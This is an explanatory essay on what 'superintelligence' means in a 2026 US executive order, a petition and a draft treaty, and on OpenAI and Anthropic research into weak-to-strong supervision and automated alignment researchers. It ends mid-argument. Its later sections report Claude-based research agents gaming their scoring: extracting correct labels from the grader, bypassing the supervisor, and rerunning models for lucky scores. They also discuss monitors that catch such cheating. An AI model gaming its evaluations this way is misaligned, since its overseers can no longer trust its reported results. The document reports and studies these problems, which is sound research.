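Politics can't explain how the word "superintelligence" first entered company plans. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) points out that Meta's phrase was more than a year older than the order. The company Safe Superintelligence was older still, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, had no reason to please an American president.

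The companies' own texts give some evidence that they use the word to recruit. Safe Superintelligence's founding statement ends by inviting engineers to do their "life's work" there, and Suleyman's essay ends with a link to Microsoft's vacancies. An ambitious researcher would probably rather build a superintelligence than improve an office assistant. However, Fortune (2025) reported Altman's claim that Meta was also offering signing bonuses of $100 million to poach AI staff. Altman runs a rival company, but if his claim is even roughly right, Meta didn't expect to attract researchers with the goal of superintelligence alone.

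The marketing explanation has mixed support. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) quotes Axios, which described the new vocabulary as an attempt by Trump and the chief executives to shed AI's "toxic branding". It also cites a poll in which 68% of people backed a bill to slow AI down. A new name might therefore seem attractive, but "superintelligence" is an odd choice for calming people because much of the writing about it concerns machines that nobody can control.

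The word "superintelligence" has not reliably impressed investors either. In October 2025, Alphabet's shares rose after it reported strong growth in search and cloud revenue. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with investors' impatience with Meta, which planned to exceed that year's spending of $70 billion to $72 billion as Zuckerberg pursued superintelligence. A year later, while Meta was trying to raise nearly $100 billion, he was still using the word, either because he thought it would appeal more to investors this time or because he believes what he says.

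Belief is the hardest of these motives to test, but there is some evidence for it. Altman doesn't always talk his company up. Two weeks after *Reflections*, he complained that online hype was out of control and said that OpenAI had not yet built AGI, though Fortune (2025) reported that posts by OpenAI's own employees had helped start the rumours. In December 2024 he had told an interviewer, in a remark quoted by Time, that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" from there to superintelligence. Someone who believes that has an honest reason to start talking about superintelligence instead, although doing so is also useful to a company that needs money for many more years of research.

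The companies' enormous spending shows that they expect demand for AI to keep growing, but it is weaker evidence that they expect to build superintelligence. Alibaba's data centres would pay for themselves without anyone building a superintelligence if customers rented enough computing power to run ordinary models.

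## Definitions in a US order, a petition and a draft treaty

A government that wants to rename, regulate or ban superintelligence has to decide which systems the term covers, whereas a company can leave it undefined in its mission statement. President Trump's executive order of September 2026 uses a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. A Future of Life Institute petition from autumn 2025 describes a system that nobody has built. A draft treaty from the same autumn would forbid training many models that few people call superintelligent.

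### What Executive Order 14434 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", though the order doesn't explain what that involves.

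The order doesn't require agencies to reword earlier regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions, and it can't change the wording of statutes. An agency may therefore have to describe a programme as "Super Intelligence" while quoting a law that calls the same thing "artificial intelligence". The order also gives nobody a right to sue over it.

Trump's stated reason is that the term "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. In Section 1, he claims that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term came into use seventy years ago. He credits frontier systems with helping Americans do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain of human endeavour".

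Most of the praise in Section 1 is for what people can achieve with the machines' help, whereas Bostrom's similar-sounding "virtually all domains" was part of a comparison between the abilities of machines and those of people. A tool can let people do things that were previously impossible without being smarter than they are, as a microscope does. The order does compare the machines with the expectations of the 1950s, but even that comparison is doubtful, because Turing warned in 1951 that machines would take control, which goes well beyond anything a frontier model has done.

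### The old definition under a new name

Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), part of a law that Congress enacted in January 2021. The U.S. Code (2022) describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to do three things:

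- perceive its environment;
- turn what it perceives into a model, by automated analysis;
- use the model to work out options for information or action.

The definition doesn't require the system to do any of this well. It specifies no comparison group, margin or level of reliability, and a system that does a single task can qualify. A system can therefore receive the new name without having the abilities that Trump gives as the reason for it.

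A practical argument for borrowing the old definition is that it makes the order easy to follow, because staff only have to replace one term with another. If "Super Intelligence" had applied only to very capable systems, an agency with a simple fraud detector would have had no approved word for it.

### The new definition that was due in November

The order treats the borrowed definition as provisional. It gave the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. The proposal must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and include any changes needed in other statutes.

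As of 4 December, there appeared to be no published text of the proposal and no public report that the assistant had submitted it. This doesn't show that he missed the deadline. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public.

The definition will be difficult to draft because "amplify human ingenuity" is hard to turn into a test. A definition that set a high bar could also narrow other laws that use the same term. Suppose a law required banks to explain any loan decision made by "artificial intelligence", and Congress then limited that term to systems that outperform experts in most fields. The law would no longer cover an ordinary loan-scoring program, even though it still decided who got a loan.

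Arnold & Porter advises companies to watch the process because a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under existing laws. Only Congress can make that change. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the new Congress may have little interest in writing Trump's preferred term into law.

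### The accord, the task force and the talks with China

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary agreement has four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

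The accord calls for these measures at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so its commitments and its title cover different things. Under the order, a firm that makes only spam filters produces "Super Intelligence", but the accord's commitments don't apply to it. "Frontier model" is also vague, but it is much closer to what the signatories were worried about.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". In the order's sense, this means leading in AI. It can't have Bostrom's meaning, because no country has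 a superintelligence and so none could continue to lead in it.

The term had already come up in diplomacy by late September, when Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can hold talks under different names, but any agreement limiting what either may build would need a shared definition.

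Trump has used the term loosely. In early November he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that want to become rich "by having them", as quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The word "them" suggests that he meant data centres, whose use of electricity and water was a political issue at the time.

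### Arguments about the new name

White House spokesperson Liz Huston argued that the government should use a name that reflects "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Trump has justified the change by calling "artificial intelligence" a "very bad and inaccurate name".

He is partly right. "Artificial intelligence" covers everything from a spam filter to GPT-6 Astra, so the term gives the public little idea of how much the best systems have improved. But the new name is no more informative, because the order applies it to exactly the same systems. It is also less accurate, because it suggests a level of ability that most of them plainly lack.

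Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, concerns that a new name does not address.

Some of the criticism concerns the meaning of the word. Trump was already using the phrase a week before the order, when Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasted the president's relabelling with the original meaning. Federal documents and newspapers now use almost the same word for very different things. In December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still used "superintelligence" for models that exceed human-level intelligence, which is a low bar by Bostrom's standard because it doesn't specify a margin or a range of tasks.

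Other critics object to Trump's threat to require the term. After the midterm elections, he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would "soon be making that term mandatory". The free-speech group FIRE's *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* argues that requiring companies or the public to use the term would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. FIRE accepts that the government can standardize its employees' official language. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason magazine, compared the idea to the language policing that Trump has criticized among progressives, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

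The SEC could pressure companies to use "super intelligence" by issuing guidance or having its staff question companies whose filings use another term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with an analysis of costs and benefits, as The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains, and companies could challenge it in court. The commission can also tell companies that a term would mislead investors, but that power seems better suited to discouraging "super intelligence" than to requiring it, because an investor is more likely to misunderstand a company that calls its spam filter "super intelligence" than one that calls it AI.

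Lawyers who advise companies have been calmer. Arnold & Porter conclude that the order changes very little for now, because it amends no statute, places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. Trump's October post calling people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy named no penalties either. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, sees a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes but no change yet in the legal definitions.

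The lawyers advise companies that deal with the government to check the wording of their proposals and filings, and to consider keeping the original terms when they cite existing laws or contracts. The accord is voluntary but could have more effect than the order, because courts and regulators may come to treat its measures as the standard of care for the whole industry.

### The Future of Life Institute's petition

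The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such AI until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

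This definition is close to Bostrom's. It specifies the tasks, the comparison group and, roughly, the margin, but not how reliable the system must be or whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together.

The definition is probably precise enough for a petition, because people can agree that they don't want superintelligence built without agreeing on exactly where it begins. It would be much harder to enforce as a law, since it describes a finished system but the ban would apply to developing one. A company halfway through training a model can't be sure how capable it will become, so it could honestly claim to be building something less than a superintelligence. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

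### A treaty that limits computation

The following month, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed plan for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and includes the full text of a draft treaty.

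The introduction to the draft treaty describes artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Article II instead applies the term to AI that is "sufficiently superhuman" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that excelled at virology and hacking but wrote poor poetry might meet the Article II definition but not the one in the introduction. The Article II definition makes sense for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, since an AI might not need to surpass humans at every task to cause it.

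No inspector could safely test whether a system meets the definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. The treaty therefore treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to create a superintelligence. The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model.

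| What the treaty measures | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | developers must report the run, use only approved techniques, and get permission from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| AI chips in one place or linked together | the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | the chips must be in a monitored facility |

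The limit on chips makes it harder to break the other limits in secret. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision that the treaty uses. At full speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in:

10²² / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 632,000 seconds

At full speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed for long. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would have to register their computers.

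Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limits low because they don't know where the danger begins. The ban starts below the compute already used to train some models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. One precedent they cite is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Numerical limits like this avoid disputes about what words mean.

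The approach grows weaker as researchers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP *t* years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A model trained just within the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months.

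The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits, whereas US officials in the 1990s raised their threshold for "high-performance" computers. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and "normally a bad idea". The ban would require officials to separate forbidden AI research from the rest of computer science, which is much harder than setting a limit on FLOP.

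They also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers, and that the plan could fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with few chips. Still, two governments that distrust each other could check compliance with most of these limits without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Four systems under the three texts

| System | "Super Intelligence" under the US order? | Superintelligence under the petition? | Superintelligence under the treaty? | Could someone train it under the treaty? |
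|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from examples | yes | no | no | yes, without permission |
| GPT-4 | yes | no | no | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | no | probably not | no |
| A system better than everyone at everything | yes | only if its lead is significant | depends on what it could do | almost certainly not |

A spam filter that learns from messages meets the definition in the US Code. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. It builds a model of which words tend to appear in spam and uses the model to decide where each new message goes. A filter that only followed handwritten rules might not qualify, because it wouldn't build a model by automated analysis. Training a simple filter might take around 10¹² operations, one ten-billionth of the treaty's lowest limit.

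GPT-4 meets the order's definition as easily as the filter does. It falls far short of the petition's definition because it was weak at planning and contest mathematics. OpenAI has never disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. People could keep using existing copies, because the treaty restricts training much more than use.

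Astra beats most people at many things, but its results are too uneven to meet the petition's test, and OpenAI's agents often needed help with long research tasks. It is harder to show by experiment that Astra couldn't destroy humanity, but a system that needs this much help probably couldn't carry out a plan to do so. The treaty would clearly prohibit its training. Even if the 100,000 Nvidia chips that Huang credited for Astra were no faster than H100s and ran at half speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

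Even the imaginary system may not clearly count as superintelligent, because "better than everyone at everything" doesn't specify a margin. If it beats the best person at each task by 1%, it arguably doesn't "significantly" outperform anyone. It might not be able to destroy humanity either, although many fast copies working together might. Article I of the treaty bans developing superintelligence by any means, so training the system would be legal only if its developers didn't know what they were building and found a method that needed very little computation.

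The US order relies on the US Code's definition of artificial intelligence, which refers to objectives that people have set. A lawyer might therefore argue that it excludes this last system, a machine that chose its own goals, though it would be strange to leave out the system that people most fear. The better reading is probably that the machine still counts as long as it *can* work towards human objectives.

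### A bill that would ban human-level AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One part of their definition resembles the treaty's and covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The other part sets a much lower bar and covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

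The word "match" makes this closer to a definition of AGI, and "a broad range" is easier to satisfy than "essentially all". Astra would probably qualify. Even GPT-4 might have qualified, since OpenAI claimed it performed at human level on a range of professional and academic tests.

The bill's summary doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. If a law used the same wording, lawyers could end up repeating in court the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam ranking. The proposed penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with emerging support in both parties, although divided government makes it uncertain what will pass.

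## OpenAI's superalignment programme and the weak-to-strong experiment

The Future of Life Institute's petition would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it. OpenAI had started its superalignment team to work on controlling superintelligence more than two years before the petition. The team's best-known work is an experiment in which a small language model supervises a much larger one.

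OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment, and that it aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

### Why the announcement said "superintelligence"

OpenAI explained in a footnote that it wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". It was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it chose to aim for the harder target. OpenAI thought superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade.

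The choice of "superintelligence" also fits the technical problem, because training on human ratings works only while people can judge the answers. OpenAI expected this to break down for AI "much smarter than humans". Like Bostrom's definition, that phrase requires a large margin over humans, but OpenAI's phrase doesn't list the tasks on which AI must achieve it. OpenAI was therefore using "superintelligence" to describe a future system that it admitted it didn't know how to control, rather than to praise an existing product.

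### A human-level researcher first

OpenAI planned to first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would do the same kind of work as the team's own staff, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that work and align successively more capable systems. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes this second stage as using the trustworthy researcher "to solve the rest of the problem".

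Starting at human level makes sense because a human colleague could still check the automated researcher's work, for example by reading an experiment's code and rerunning it. A company could also run thousands of copies of one competent automated researcher. But any mistake or hidden aim in the first system could affect every system it helps to align.

OpenAI listed three jobs that would make the first system trustworthy:

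1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. This would use AI to help evaluate other AI, and would require understanding how a model generalizes from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Train some misaligned models on purpose and find out whether the checks catch them.

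It added that a solution would have to include evidence that convinces other researchers.

"Human-level" is clearer here than in most product launches, because the task is alignment research and the comparison group is presumably the people who do it. But OpenAI didn't specify how good the system had to be or which parts of a researcher's job it had to cover. (Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua later redefined superalignment as a problem of learning from noisy labels.)

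### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. A shortage in the first year was a bad sign, but it didn't strictly break OpenAI's promise, because the 20% of computing power was to be spread over four years.

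Leike joined Anthropic later that month. He and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, continued this line of research there.

### How a small model supervises a large one

Collin Burns and eleven colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. They wanted to know whether people could supervise a model much more capable than themselves. They had no such model to test, so they used GPT-4 in its place and replaced the human supervisor with a model about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

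The experiment has three steps. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive.

1. The researchers train the small model on reviews with correct labels. It then labels a new set of reviews and makes many mistakes. These are the weak labels.
2. They train the large model on the weak labels, without showing it the correct ones.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

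They then calculate the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 75, and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small model, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

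A student model can outperform the teacher whose answers it learned from. If the small model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a student that copied it perfectly would also score 60. To score 75, the student has to give a different answer from the small model on at least 15 questions. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its teacher because a large model learns a great deal before anyone gives it labels. GPT-4 may already be able to tell a positive review from a negative one, so the labels would only have to specify which question to answer.

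PGR needs to be read alongside the scores it is calculated from. If the weak score is 60 and the ceiling is only 62, a one-point gain by chance gives a PGR of 50%.

### Results for language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of ChatGPT's answers human raters preferred.

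| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of the best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | about 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | nearly 80% with a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | higher when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points higher after extra training on the text of the answers |

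The large models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the results were worst for reward modelling, the closest of the three kinds of task to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

OpenAI's two-level plan relies on aligning increasingly capable systems one after another. The researchers tested a similar chain, in which the smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one again, and so on. In chess, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the larger ones directly, especially for the largest students. In early tests it helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling, so the experiment gives OpenAI's plan only limited support.

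### What the confidence loss does

Training on weak labels rewards a model for copying its supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. The team could have stopped training at the best moment only by checking the correct labels, but the experiment was meant to simulate supervision without them.

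The confidence loss gives the student some credit for keeping its own answer. (A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible.) In simplified form:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own best guess

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own guess counts. Suppose the weak label is "positive", but the student thinks there is only a 20% chance that the review is positive. If α is 0, training pushes that estimate towards 100%. If α is 0.75, the two terms together pull it towards 25%, so the student still answers "negative".

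With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The method strengthens the student's confident mistakes as well as its correct answers. It did slightly worse than plain training for small students, presumably because their guesses were less reliable than those of larger students. No method the team tried worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

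### How a real superhuman system would differ

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two main ways in which their experiment may be too easy.

The first concerns imitation, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model that learns from human ratings might therefore give the answer a human would give, including the human's mistakes, even if it could work out a better one. For example, a medical model might call a drug safe because its raters wrongly believe it is. GPT-4 had no comparable practice in predicting a small model's errors. In the experiment, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

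The other difference is in the training data. People wrote most of the text that GPT-4 learned from, and that text probably contains many questions like those in the tests, with good answers. GPT-4 may already have learned the ability the researchers wanted directly from these examples, so even poor labels could bring it out. No human has written examples of superhuman work, so a future model's best abilities may be harder to bring out.

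The team ran one experiment without this advantage, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The newer models did much better than AlexNet. This is a useful check, but it covers only image recognition, which people already do well.

Another problem is that PGR can't be calculated without correct labels. If nobody can judge the answers to a task, researchers can't train the model that sets the ceiling or score the student. They could still measure PGR on easier tasks, but they would have to guess whether the same method works on tasks that nobody can judge.

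### Why this doesn't show that GPT-4 was superhuman

GPT-4 represented a superhuman model in the experiment because it was much stronger than the model supervising it, not because it was better than people. The method works with any pair of models that has a large enough gap in capability, and the team lists this flexibility as an advantage.

The tests couldn't have shown that GPT-4 was superhuman. In reward modelling, the correct labels were human preferences, so a perfect score would have meant perfect agreement with the raters. On the language tasks, the team compared GPT-4 with smaller models and with its own performance when trained on correct labels, not with people.

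Researchers can use the experiment to compare supervision methods before superhuman systems exist, and to reject those that fail even in this easier setting. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a method could rely on features that a real superhuman system would lack.

### Nine copies of Claude work on the same problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study combined OpenAI's experiment with the first level of its plan by giving the weak-to-strong problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Leike and Kirchner are among the co-authors.

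The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so neither model was superhuman. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23% on a task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents reached 97% after five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 10% for reward modelling, because the models and data were different. But they show that agents can do much better than two competent researchers on a well-defined problem when the agents can run far more experiments.

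Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method reached 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but the technical report gives its earlier PGR as 78%, so the method that reached 97% may not have been tested in production.

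The agents also found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and warned that the result doesn't mean frontier models are "general-purpose alignment scientists".

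The agents could submit methods for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have kept one that was merely lucky on that test. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on other tasks are better evidence that the method works.

### Claude's attempts to fix ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from this stand-in problem to actual bad behaviour. They studied ten failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

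For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Other agents first surveyed the research literature, and then the five worked for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The five weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

The score for each benchmark looks much like PGR:

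share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Here the lower end is the untrained model's score, and the upper end is a perfect score instead of a measured ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, one of the averages that Fourati applied to AGI scores, so a method would get zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

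Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. In a separate week-long run, agents reduced all ten failures together in larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of GLM-4.

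### A human baseline with one attempt each

The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

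This is a better comparison group than most claims about AI have, but the contest was unequal. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. That difference matters a great deal because one small flaw could reduce an idea's score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

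The best ideas on deception were also quite similar. Both the human and the agents proposed training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agents did better with their version, but this doesn't show that they understood something the researchers had missed. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

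In another test, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This is stronger evidence that the agents didn't need a human to suggest a method, though people still chose the problem and wrote the rules.

### How far the August results go

The choice of benchmarks mattered as much as the agents' skill, because agents that work towards a narrow measure can produce a fix that works only on that measure. One team could see its score on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two similar benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and made the model worse by 11.9% in the other.

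The improved models also lost some ability to follow instructions. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Passing therefore rules out a collapse in instruction-following, but not a loss that users would notice.

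A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by luck, which one agent called "just a lottery". None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But the monitor could miss cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The part of the study closest to OpenAI's original question used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one, with only about 2,400 examples, brought Opus to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

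That is an impressive result for so little data, but weak evidence about a superintelligence. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That gap is far smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's experiment. The early Opus had also already received some alignment training. Sonnet worked towards a score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so part of the gain may not carry over to other situations.

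The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. All ten failures were familiar enough to have benchmarks. A new failure that appears only in more capable models would have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

### Could automated researchers produce a false sense of safety?

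In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a plan like OpenAI's could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is secretly working against people. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe.

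If people train an AI on their own judgments of alignment research, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be a dangerous system that a company has already released.

This argument is compatible with the August study, which deliberately avoided such tasks by using benchmarks, but it limits what the study can show about the second level of OpenAI's plan. An automated researcher might be superhuman at raising benchmark scores and still be worse than a careful person at interpreting them.

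Bowkis and colleagues also point out that many pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if copies of the same AI designed all three tests and gave them the same flaw, all three could miss it as much as 10% of the time.

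## Whether the labels mislead discussions of alignment

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment used GPT-4 to represent a future superhuman model, and the team listed how the two would differ. Those differences are easier to forget if people call today's models superintelligent, because the same word then covers both GPT-4 and the model it represents. Critics also complain that the word hides oversight problems that have already begun, leaves people without a name for the extreme case, and draws attention away from present harms.

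### Good behaviour that people can check

The complaint about evidence runs as follows.

1. People can check much of what present models do, and most of that work is acceptable.
2. The hardest part of aligning a superintelligence concerns work that people can't check.
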